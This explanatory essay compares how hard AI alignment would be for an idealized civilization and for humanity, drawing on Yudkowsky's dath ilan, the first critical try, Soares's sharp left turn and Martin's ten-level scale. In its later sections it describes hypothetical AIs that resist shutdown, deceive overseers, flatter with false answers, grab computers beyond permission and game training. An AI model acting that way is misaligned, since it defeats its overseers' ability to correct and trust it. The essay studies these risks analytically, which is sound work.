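# How hard AI alignment is for an ideal civilization and for the actual one

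## What it means for alignment to be hard, and hard for whom

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers or overseers intend, even as it becomes more capable than they are. People worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi et al., 2025) defines it similarly, as "a system surpassing all humans across measured domains". The overseers of such a system could not check its work by doing it themselves, and if the system pursued a goal they had not intended, it might well succeed.

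Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Some of the most pessimistic think a patient, well-coordinated civilization could align a superintelligence, but ours probably won't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made this comparison most often, using a fictional world and a thought experiment in which people have a century to retry failed attempts. Whether the comparison is right depends a good deal on what "hard" means.

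### The first critical try

Much of the pessimism starts from what Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) calls the first critical try, which is the first attempt to align a system capable of killing or disempowering everyone if the attempt fails. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, but a bad enough mistake with a dangerous one leaves nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) uses space probes to argue the point. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no ground test would have reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky thinks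 moving from AIs that can't kill us to AIs that can will change conditions far more than moving from a test chamber to space does.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties the idea of a first critical try to the moment when an AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. Having only one try makes failure permanent, but it doesn't make failure likely. A sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complex things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to learn from.

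The worry therefore also depends on the premise that lessons from weaker AIs won't carry over well enough to stronger ones. One commenter under *Irretrievability* called this a quantitative disagreement about how much transfers, and doubted that the essay's arguments could settle how much. That seems right. The Mars Observer shows that transfer can fail even for serious people who understand the physics, but we can't infer from it how often transfer will fail for AI.

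### What "hard" leaves unsaid

How hard a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it, what resources they have, and what standard they are aiming for. We can write the chance of success as S(p, a), where p is the technical problem, including the standard that counts as solving it, and a is the actor, including its people, knowledge, time, money, number of tries, and the care it takes. When someone calls a problem easy or hard for a particular actor, real or imagined, that actor is the reference actor.

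*Irretrievability* varies both the problem and the actor. When the problem is sending a probe to Mars, NASA nearly succeeds, while medieval alchemists would make no progress. If the NASA of the 1970s instead tried to build a contagious virus that stops people aging, its professionalism would barely help, because nobody in 1970 had a theory of what such a virus would look like. Seriousness raises S a great deal for some problems and hardly at all for others, and much of the argument about alignment is over which kind of problem it is.

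How hard alignment is also depends on what counts as success. *AGI Ruin* sets a low standard. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carries out some pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and says that if there are any survivors, "you solved alignment". Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* recalls a much higher standard, an early picture of systems to which people would happily give almost arbitrary power. Carlsmith now thinks this is the wrong standard and asks for something narrower, which includes being able to get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits from some superintelligent agents. Under Yudkowsky's standard, "alignment is hard" means that even bare survival is hard, which makes it a far more alarming claim than under the standard Carlsmith gave up.

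Time and tries are separate resources. *AGI Ruin* says that a deadline with unlimited safe retries would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and so would a single try with unlimited time. It argues that humanity faces both limits at once. The deadline comes from the spread of chips and algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Actors can partly control how much time they have. Powerful actors can delay the deadline by holding back, and a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who largely defends Yudkowsky's argument, says that a treaty "would drastically help".

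### Three claims that people run together

With S(p, a) in hand, it is easier to keep apart three things a pessimist might mean:

1. *The problem is hard for anyone.* S(p, a) is low for every actor worth considering, including very careful ones.
2. *The problem is hard for us.* S(p, a) is low when a is our civilization making good use of what it has.
3. *We will probably fail.* S(p, a) is low when a is our civilization behaving as it actually will.

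If alignment is hard even for an ideal civilization, it is hard for us, and if it is hard for us even at our best, we will probably fail at it. But it could be hard for us without being hard for an ideal civilization, and we could fail at it even if it were easy. For example, a company might know how to align its system but release it before doing the work because it fears that a rival will get there first.

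In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues that if developers only need to train away problems they can detect and evaluate, alignment is about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and failing at it would be "particularly embarrassing". Hubinger doesn't expect that failure, but thinks it very possible that the true difficulty is closer to that of the Apollo program.

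Yudkowsky's forecasts sometimes combine two of the claims. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his April 2022 announcement that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". This predicts both failure and a lack of effort. If people don't try very hard, the outcome will be weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

Uncertainty about p weakens the link further. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that our civilization would have a 60 percent chance of solving it if it is easy and a 2 percent chance if it is hard. The overall chance of success is then 31 percent, so this person expects failure while giving even odds that the problem is easy.

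### Brainpower, labor and years

Even when people are discussing the same actor, they measure difficulty in different units. In an exchange on an online forum, for example, one commenter argued that starting to make progress on alignment takes significantly more brainpower than starting to make progress on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better. The main reason was feedback, since capabilities researchers can usually see whether performance went up, while it is much harder to tell whether a system will keep pursuing the same goal as it gets much smarter. The commenter added, as personal evidence they did not expect to persuade anyone, that neither they nor their smarter colleagues had managed to get properly started on alignment.

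The other participant shared the guess about brainpower but thought it only weak evidence about difficulty for a society. Newton's work on mechanics, Maxwell's on electromagnetism and Shannon's on information theory probably demanded more individual intelligence than helping to invent decent steam engines or rockets. Yet the engines and rockets were harder for society to produce, because they took more person-hours and probably more frustration and personal risk. The first commenter agreed, and guessed that alignment is hard both for individuals and for society.

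The historical ranking is also a guess, since nobody in the exchange counted hours, but the distinction between brainpower and labor doesn't depend on it. Which of two problems is harder can change with the measure used. Maxwell's equations were harder than the rocket in terms of the minimum brainpower required, but easier in terms of labor. This matters when comparing civilizations, because they can differ in one resource and not the other. A country that triples its engineering workforce will probably get its rocket sooner but may get no closer to Maxwell's equations.

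Calendar time is a third unit, and adding labor can't always reduce how much of it is needed. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, which hiring more people does not shorten. So 184 researchers with 25 years can finish the job (180 on the short pieces, four on the long ones), but a million researchers with 24 years cannot. If AGI is 26 years away, Soares says, bringing it two years closer is "a death sentence", even if doing so completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

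A commenter objected that Soares's examples of slow, sequential work came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up when more people join, as it does in wartime. Someone in the thread replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that a large workforce could become useful once somebody works out what solving it would involve.

Using AIs as alignment researchers might increase the research time available. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed, which would provide 100,000 researcher-years per calendar year. In Soares's model, the tenfold speed would also cut a 25-year piece of research to two and a half years, provided the emulations could do that kind of conceptual work. But an actor can count AI researchers among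 its resources only if it has already aligned them well enough to rely on their work. According to the essay, these systems would eventually have to align AIs much smarter than themselves, but their task would at least start out similar to ours.

### Difficulty in itself and difficulty relative to capabilities

The absolute difficulty of alignment is how hard it is to align a system at all. Its relative difficulty is how much harder it is to build an aligned system than to build an equally capable one without aligning it. One can be low while the other is high.

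Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, makes a relative claim about two projects with the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky claims the careful project will normally take longer by at least 50 percent or two years, whichever is less. For example, it would take at least three years if the careless project took two, and at least twelve if the careless project took ten. Yudkowsky says alignment could be easy in theory and still add this much time in practice.

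*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* accepts Yudkowsky's view that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which means roughly that an AI's skills carry over to new situations more readily than its good intentions do. But it denies that this shows alignment to be extremely difficult. It argues that the difficulty depends on whether developers can build a system that robustly wants to stay aligned before its capabilities take off. If they can't, they die however large the gap is. The author leans toward thinking the absolute difficulty is extremely high, but admits to having no strong argument for it. One reply suggests that it could be lower than it looks, since an AI with roughly the right goals would have reason to find and repair its own flaws.

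Which of the two measures matters more depends on the actor. A civilization with no rivals can easily spend two extra years on alignment, so only the absolute difficulty can make it fail. A company with a six-month lead can fail because of the relative difficulty alone, even if every technical step is easy. Imagining a world without a race therefore leaves out one of the ways alignment can be hard.

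### Nature or conduct

In the strongest form of the comparison, two civilizations whose members are about equally intelligent face the same technical problem, p. S(p, a) is low for ours and high for the other, which has more time, better coordination and more caution. The whole gap comes from idealizations, the respects in which the imagined actor is better than the actual one. Since humans could in principle have had that time, coordination and caution, our failure would be a failure of conduct.

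The thesis is weaker if the ideal civilization also has smarter researchers, because part of the gap then comes from a difference in ability. The thesis also assumes that p can stay the same while the actor changes, which is disputable.

Much practical advice depends on whether the main obstacle is the alignment problem itself or how people handle it. If it is the problem itself, so that S(p, a) is low for every actor humanity could plausibly become, another twenty years of careful research would help little. The sensible course is then not to build superintelligence at all, or to wait until people are much better at thinking about the problem. If the obstacle is people's conduct, delay and coordination raise the chance of success, and governments and companies that refuse them bear responsibility for what happens. Either diagnosis can support a halt, but the first gives it no natural end,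 while the second treats it as time to work on alignment.

Experiments on AI systems provide evidence about p, while budgets, release decisions and treaties provide evidence about a. Someone who confuses the two can take a reckless release as a sign that the problem itself is hard, or a failed experiment as a sign that the researchers were careless.

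## Yudkowsky's ideal civilizations: dath ilan and a century of retries

Yudkowsky has described two imaginary civilizations that could align a superintelligence. One is dath ilan, a fictional world that holds back computing while a secret project works on alignment. The other is humanity more or less as it is, but with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. Both are far more patient than we are. Dath ilan can take as long as it wants but gets only one critical try, while humanity in the thought experiment can try again after any mistake.

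### Dath ilan

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan on April Fools' Day 2014, in a post claiming that he was an average person from a parallel Earth and that none of his ideas were original. A question-and-answer session and several long stories followed. *Dath Ilan*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid, describes a world with one government, about a billion people, and technology no more advanced than ours. Its schools teach rationality. The Keepers, an order whose members train in rationality much harder than anyone else, act as a counterweight to the government. When a dath ilani scientist thought of nuclear weapons, she talked to the Keepers before telling the government.

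Thomas Kwa's *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the passages that bear on AI. A few generations before one of the stories, the highest Keeper meets secretly with the nine legislators and then addresses a closed emergency assembly of 324 representatives. She tells them that civilization must turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving. It will slow or halt several major technologies, and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, will appear to burn out or retire but will actually join a secret project under maximum security. She could explain the reasons to the representatives but doesn't, because even that would add to the risk.

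Most dath ilani never learn why any of this happened. The narrator of the 2014 post remembers that computing stalled about ten years before he left and that nobody at home talked about advanced machine intelligence, but he connects the two only after reaching Earth. He also remembers a surprising amount of publicity for one branch of decision theory. He suspects that the AI developers were relying on it and that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check it for mistakes.

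Yudkowsky's *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, an excerpt from the fiction, describes some of the project's work on corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The researchers work out how they would build a limited AI in an emergency, but they refuse to build one in advance. They would give it a task with limits on time and effort, and it would stop searching once it had an adequate solution. It would also avoid modeling other minds in detail. Making it accept its off switch "presents no challenge at all to them". They are much warier of an AI that understands corrigibility deeply enough to fill in whatever its builders forgot, and nobody on the project would try that in a system they had to build quickly.

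In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a character reports that prediction markets, with the Keepers allowed to trade, give a 97 percent chance that civilization will eventually revive the people it froze at death. According to Kwa, Yudkowsky confirmed the implication that dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds, so S(p, dath ilan) is about 0.97. Because the figure was invented for a story, it is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believes but no evidence about alignment itself.

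The figure also assumes a population far more intelligent than ours, not just people like us with better institutions. Yudkowsky and Ravid put dath ilan's average IQ at 143 in Earth terms, the result of generations of government subsidies for "heritage optimization". About one person in 500 on Earth scores that high. If scores vary around the average there as much as they do here, dath ilan has more than 120 million people above 160, while Earth has roughly 250,000. IQ scores are unreliable at the far end of the scale, but on any reading dath ilan has vastly more potential researchers. If Earth fails and dath ilan succeeds, the gap comes partly from conduct and partly from talent, and the fiction gives no way to separate the two.

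Some readers doubt that dath ilan is a coherent world. One commenter on the question-and-answer session couldn't see how a transparent, self-correcting culture could hide a conspiracy against faster computers, since whichever company built the fastest ones would drive the others out of business. Another thought that higher intelligence wouldn't fix bad incentives, because smarter drug companies would hide errors better as smarter regulators tolerated fewer of them, leaving patients no better off. Someone replied that most such incentive problems would never arise if the average citizen understood the prisoner's dilemma and basic economics. A third reader complained that when people asked how dath ilan had solved some problem, Yudkowsky often answered only that it is good at coordinating.

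*Review Planecrash*, an essay on the longest treatment of dath ilan, shows that this is a little unfair. Yudkowsky worked out the voting system in detail, including who holds whose vote and how quickly a voter can take it back. Dath ilan also spends more on making sure its citizens could defeat a corrupted military than on the military itself. But this design doesn't explain how a world like ours could come to adopt it. Dath ilan is useful as a list of what Yudkowsky thinks would be enough, but we learn much less from it about whether Earth could have had those things.

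### The same shortfall under two names

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions in an online chat with anonymous invited participants. One asked whether his grim outlook was due mainly to technical or social difficulties, and he said it was the technical ones. Even if the social situation were vastly better, he argued, somebody else would build AGI three months or two years after the leaders did, and neither a handful of cooperating projects nor a handful of governments could prevent it unless they were willing to start nuclear wars.

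The participant said this sounded like a very large coordination problem, because humanity as a whole couldn't agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a world with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a civilization that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only in a single hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do anything like that. He said that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem."

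Two people can agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether alignment is a technical problem or a coordination problem, because they differ over which estimates could change. Suppose alignment takes thirty years of work, the leading project is two years ahead of its rivals, and the best realistic treaty would extend that lead to five. Someone who treats five years as the limit will call the problem technical, because only a much faster method would finish the work in time. Someone with dath ilan in mind will call it a coordination problem, because a world able to wait thirty years would not need a faster method.

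Yudkowsky's label therefore depends on a forecast about politics, and he later had some doubts about that forecast. In 2023 he published an article in *Time* calling for a moratorium on further AI training runs. He told an interviewer the next day that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends told him that people outside the tech industry rather liked it. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." If he did, part of what he called a technical problem in 2021 was a failure to coordinate all along, though nothing about AI had changed. (A low forecast can also help to make itself true, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a preface to the chat.)

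Another participant asked why a few coordinated projects couldn't build an aligned AGI and use it to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky said that aligning anything powerful enough to do that was too hard to do in the two years before the others caught up. If he is right, friendly relations among the leading developers would help little, and coordination would have to cover nearly everyone or last for decades.

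### A hundred years and unlimited retries

The other ideal actor, in *AGI Ruin*, is a civilization with 100 years and unlimited retries. In the version that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that any of the difficulties on his list is impossible "to merely human science and engineering" under those conditions. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he made the same concession there for unlimited years and unlimited retries, and said that the usual process of science assumes we have both.

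This actor is "merely human", which makes it quite unlike dath ilan. It has no Keepers, and nobody in it has an IQ of 143. But every time an AGI destroys all the galaxies, its people can go back in time four years and try again. Yudkowsky thinks that within a hundred years they would find out which clever ideas work.

Retries would help even people who learned nothing from them. If each attempt took four years, a century would allow 25. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. In the thought experiment, people also remember what went wrong, so their odds should improve as they go.

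No budget can buy a second attempt at alignment after an AI has killed everybody. For space probes, retries are a resource like money and time, because an agency with a bigger budget can launch another probe. In alignment, the failed system itself prevents another attempt, so the lack of retries is part of the problem rather than a limit on the actor's resources. Unlimited retries would therefore not only improve the actor but also change the problem into a much safer one, by removing the danger that made the first critical try critical.

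That limits what anyone can conclude from the comparison. A civilization that falls short of dath ilan may be impatient or careless, but nobody is to blame for lacking a time machine, which dath ilan lacks too. The concession is also smaller than it sounds, because *AGI Ruin* attributes "practically all of the real lethality" to having to succeed on the first critical try. Yudkowsky is agreeing only that people could solve what is left of alignment after removing nearly everything he thinks makes it deadly. In his view, humans are clever enough to find the ideas, and the difficulty is that they can't safely find out which ones are wrong.

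Real developers can try to get something like retries by building systems they can correct later. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its aging battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't send a correction, and nobody could reach the lander to repair it. Yudkowsky compares such mechanisms to an airplane's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless.

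The essay doesn't dwell on the fact that Viking 1 had by then been working on Mars for six years. A way to correct mistakes can be worth having even if it eventually fails, although that is little consolation when the failure kills everyone. Nobody knows how many real retries an AI developer could get this way.

### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky's favorite metaphor for what we lack is a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if we had it, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". The textbook would change only what people know, not how hurried, divided or clever they are. Six months is less than the two-year lead he allows the front-runner, so with the textbook even our civilization would probably finish in time.

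His example of the kind of idea it would contain comes from the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. For decades most networks used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve such as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training sends an error signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its activation function. The slope of this sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which never exceeds 1/4. Over ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers hardly learn. The connection weights also scale the signal and can offset some of this. The later alternative, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal passing through active neurons.

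A student can learn the ReLU in a minute, but the field took decades to discover, validate and popularize it. Yudkowsky expects us to face the first critical try with "metaphorical sigmoids", meaning complicated and fragile methods used because nobody has found the simple ones yet. When another researcher wondered whether a single clean algorithm might align models at every scale, he answered, "It's not possible. Not for us, anyways." He thinks a future textbook might well contain such an algorithm, but that we won't get it in time.

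The analogy shows how a problem can be very hard to solve but easy once the answer is known, but it gives no reason to think alignment is such a problem. Yudkowsky picked a case where a simple fix existed, and many problems have none. The ReLU also gained acceptance because anyone could train a network with and without it and see which learned better, and alignment may not allow such a test. Dath ilan's plan amounts to writing the textbook without that kind of test at full scale, so it depends heavily on its theorists.

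*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, argues that everyone will die if any company or government builds superintelligence with something like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI. This thesis is narrower than the title, which sounds as though it covers dath ilan too, and it is compatible with thinking that people who had the textbook would be fine.

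### A normal problem that few people work on

Soares sounds more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the technical problem, but nearly as pessimistic about the outcome. He sees alignment as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field". Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, he thinks, but we have some introspective access to a working mind, and humanity has solved comparably hard problems before. Many people think he is pessimistic because he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult at a technical level, which he called "flatly false" in 2022. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts.

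Soares considers the most central hard bit to be that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let designated characters remove it from a game, and to leave the landscape of *Minecraft* mostly intact. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, in what Soares calls a sharp left turn. Its skills carry over to these fields but its willingness to be switched off doesn't, and it begins to resist shutdown and to deceive the company where that is useful.

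Soares expects this asymmetry because the same ways of thinking accurately help with many different tasks, much as the same arithmetic works for many different heaps of apples. Many tasks therefore reinforce a system's drift toward better thinking. Nothing comparable pushes its goals toward the ones its developers wanted, since good thinking can serve almost any goal. He cites humans as a precedent. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but once people became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms to prevent it.

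This is a forecast, and Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expects for it is already available, so people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. If so, a civilization that waits for visible failures before taking the problem seriously will wait too long, however capable its engineers are.

In the terms of the previous section, Soares thinks that alignment is feasible for us at our best and that we will probably fail anyway. He disagrees most sharply with Yudkowsky about the single critical try. Soares grants that we probably have to master general intelligence before we spend much time working with general intelligences, but says that this alone isn't enough to undermine his hope. *AGI Ruin*, from the same year, attributes most of the lethality to having only one try. I think Yudkowsky has the stronger case here, or at least that Soares needs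 to argue further for his. The scientific achievements Soares has in mind came after many failures that people survived, so they are weak evidence about a problem where we wouldn't survive the first serious failure.

The charge that the field isn't trying also depends on Soares's view of the problem. Many people were doing alignment research in 2022, and they were avoiding the hard bits only if the sharp left turn is real and their methods would fail when it happened. A researcher who expects alignment to generalize about as well as capabilities do would conclude from the same work that the field was trying quite hard.

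### Smarter people in place of retries

In a 2023 interview about his *Time* article, Yudkowsky said that a "sane planet" would shut AI development down and work on making humans more intelligent. He did not expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years. He wasn't sure there would be time for genetic engineering either, and also mentioned brain training with neurofeedback and running uploaded human minds on computers. He called all of these Hail Mary passes, but thought making people smarter had a chance of going right, which he would not say of making an extremely smart AI.

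This fits the 2022 benchmark. Unaugmented human scientists would succeed if they had retries, but they won't have them, so Yudkowsky wants scientists who need fewer. When someone asked how augmented humans would solve alignment, he answered that they could do it however they liked, "once they're past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He had some guesses, but he said any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder".

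That claim about difficulty is almost impossible to disprove, because any failure by an augmented group can be put down to too little augmentation. Any solvable problem is easy for a sufficiently brilliant actor, so we learn little about alignment in particular unless we know roughly how much smarter people would have to be. The claim is more useful as advice on what to do during a halt, since after a delay spent only waiting, the same researchers would still have only one try.

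One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had reinvented the AI companies' plan of handing alignment to a more capable successor, and had made it worse, since developers can control AIs in ways that nobody would accept for humans. Asked a related question in the interview, Yudkowsky said that enhancement starts from minds very similar to ours, many of which are already nice in the way we want. He also warned that breeding for one trait brings others along with it. The disagreement is over whether it is easier to trust a mind that resembles ours or one that we are free to inspect and restrain. Either way, the enhanced humans would differ from us in more than patience, so a forecast that they would succeed doesn't show that we could have.

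### If alignment has no end

All these comparisons assume that a civilization could finish solving alignment. Kaarel Hänni denies this in *alignment is infinite*. Hänni describes the big alignment problem as making things go well while minds keep getting better at thinking, forever. New ways of thinking will keep appearing, and people will have to understand each one more or less as it arrives. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have prepared for the internet, and mathematicians used the axiomatic method for two thousand years before Gödel and others discovered some of the most important facts about it. Hänni also rejects the hope that one method could handle every new case, because the method itself would have to keep developing, as mathematics does. On this view, it is confused to imagine a textbook from the future that solves alignment, because there would always be more to write.

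Hänni thinks that many smaller problems are finite, however, and that texts solving some of them could exist. There could probably be a 100,000-word text that gets humanity out of the present period of danger, if only because it might persuade people to be much more careful. Hänni guesses that we would have better than a one in 10,000 chance of writing such a text ourselves if we tried. There is probably also a text giving the source code of a mind that would spend a century destroying any AGI that anyone builds, do nothing else, and then destroy itself. It would be much harder for a readable textbook to teach us to build such a mind, though Hänni guesses that this is possible too. An AI that guards humanity indefinitely while staying ahead of it is harder still, and may never be a good idea.

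Much of Yudkowsky's benchmark is compatible with this argument, because he set such a low standard for success. The pivotal task in *AGI Ruin* is to stop others from building something lethal, which is close to what Hänni's AGI-destroying mind would do. A text for that probably exists, and a century of retries might well produce it. But if Hänni is right, a civilization can't study alignment for a hundred years, stop, and then safely build minds that can go on improving without limit. Dath ilan's secret project could get its people through the dangerous period, but it would have to continue indefinitely.

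Hänni's historical examples also give some reason for optimism. Nobody properly understood the internet in advance, but people managed anyway. Each challenge in an endless series could be manageable, as long as no single failure is fatal. So even on Hänni's view, much depends on whether people can try again after failing.

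## The ten-level scale, which grades difficulty by the technique needed

Yudkowsky measures the difficulty of alignment by imagining who could solve it. Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, published a ten-level scale in 2023, revised in 2024, that measures it by which technique would be enough. This measure still depends on people's choices about what kind of AI to build, what it must be able to do, and how carefully to train it.

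### From steam engines to training techniques

Martin started from a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who drew difficulty as a line from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". P vs. NP is the computer science question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, and mathematicians had already worked on it for half a century. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger is somewhat skeptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, but thinks it could come close.

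Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) put the difficulty of building safe advanced AI "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, the company's existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but "enough focused work" can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system smarter than people, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn others. The company added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists.

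"Enough focused work" doesn't specify who would do the work or whether they would have time. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) is more specific. It defines each level by a technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, which roughly means AI powerful enough to reshape society.

| Level | What would be enough | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | AIs stay safe as they grow, unless someone gives them clearly bad goals |
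| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People judge the AI's behavior, and training reinforces what they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | AI-generated feedback covers cases that human feedback misses |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | AIs help people supervise work they couldn't check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | AIs aligned by simpler methods help improve the oversight |
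| 6 | Oversight with interpretability | Overseers look inside the AI for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous AIs | Researchers study contained systems that defeat oversight |
| 8 | Theory | Researchers work out in advance how AIs will generalize |
| 9 | A new paradigm | Developers abandon deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

At levels 1 to 3, AIs don't strategically deceive their overseers, but they can learn goals that are slightly wrong. Martin's revision, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), gives the example of an automated researcher that tried to get around limits on its processor use and downloaded software libraries without permission. Its objective was only to complete research, and it acted despite the risk of detection. Developers can find and patch failures like this much as they do software bugs, provided progress isn't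 too fast.

From level 4 on, good behavior in front of human judges is no longer good evidence of alignment. Martin assumes that an AI aware enough of its situation to earn perfect human ratings has probably learned to please the raters. He imagines an assistant that is truthful whenever people can check its answers, but when asked whether a new policy will raise the deficit, it gives the answer its overseer prefers, because nobody can immediately tell that it is false. At level 6, an AI that schedules factories behaves perfectly until it finds a safe chance to seize more computers, so behavioral tests don't expose it. At level 7, a chess AI secretly wants to keep as many pawns as possible. Whenever training starts to change this, it makes bad moves elsewhere so that training corrects those instead.

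Levels 8 to 10 begin with Soares's sharp left turn, after which results from weaker systems no longer apply to stronger ones. Martin puts the first critical try here. At levels 1 to 3, developers can mostly learn by fixing mistakes, so Yudkowsky's argument is partly that alignment's actual difficulty is near the top of the scale.

Martin ranks the techniques by how many problems they solve, not by how much work they take. He guesses that the big jumps in work come between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, but says interpretability could be much easier than scalable oversight. Higher levels should usually take more work because most techniques build on the earlier ones. Level 9 instead replaces much of the earlier work, so a civilization that had never invested in deep learning would have far less to give up at that level than ours would.

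Improving a technique that isn't enough can also do harm. In a level-6 world, for example, better RLHF would make AIs more useful while hiding their deception. Olah advised pushing slightly beyond what researchers already do, but Martin thinks people who expect a high level may do better to start on the harder techniques.

### What "logical necessity" holds fixed

In 2023 Martin defined alignment difficulty as "the degree of complexity and effort required" to guide an AI well enough to reduce the risk from unaligned AIs. But the effort required depends on who is making it. The 2024 definition tries to be stricter by fixing the AI's architecture, the tasks it must perform, and the training data, feedback and other research input that go into it. Martin says that once these are fixed, it is "a matter of logical necessity" whether the AI does the tasks as intended, develops a deceptive goal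 or simply fails.

This is plausible because training an AI is a computation. If we also fix the random choices made during training and the situations the AI will meet, the result should be fixed too. We can write W(m, t, f) = 1 if an AI with architecture m does tasks t as intended after training with feedback f, and 0 otherwise.

But W gives only a yes or a no, and difficulty is a matter of degree. To measure it, we vary the feedback and find the lowest level on the scale at which W becomes 1, which we call L(m, t). The function L is the same for every civilization because it describes how AIs respond to training. The value of L a civilization faces depends on the AI architecture it uses and the tasks it needs done, and whether it reaches that level depends on the feedback it supplies.

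Developers choose the architecture, and their choice can affect how hard alignment is. Martin says that Constitutional AI might be enough for a language model but fail for an equally capable agent built by deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system end to end to maximize a reward. A company that picks the second design because it sells better has made alignment harder for itself. Level 9 doesn't fit the definition, since its remedy is to change the architecture, which the definition holds fixed.

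Developers also choose which feedback to use, within what they can afford. Martin expects the cost of making and checking progress to rise steeply with the level, until most institutions can't afford thorough work. AI assistance could slow that rise. If level-4 oversight can align an AI that fully automates the interpretability research needed for level 6, Martin counts the difficulty as level 4.

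The tasks are the jobs an aligned AI must do to reduce the overall risk from AI, and Martin's examples range from better cyber defense to self-replicating nanotechnology. How much the AI must do depends partly on what rival developers and hostile states are doing, so nobody chooses the tasks alone. Another researcher, Stephen McAleese, suggested putting task difficulty and feedback complexity on separate axes. Martin kept a single scale because people who expect alignment to need complex feedback also tend to think the necessary tasks are hard.

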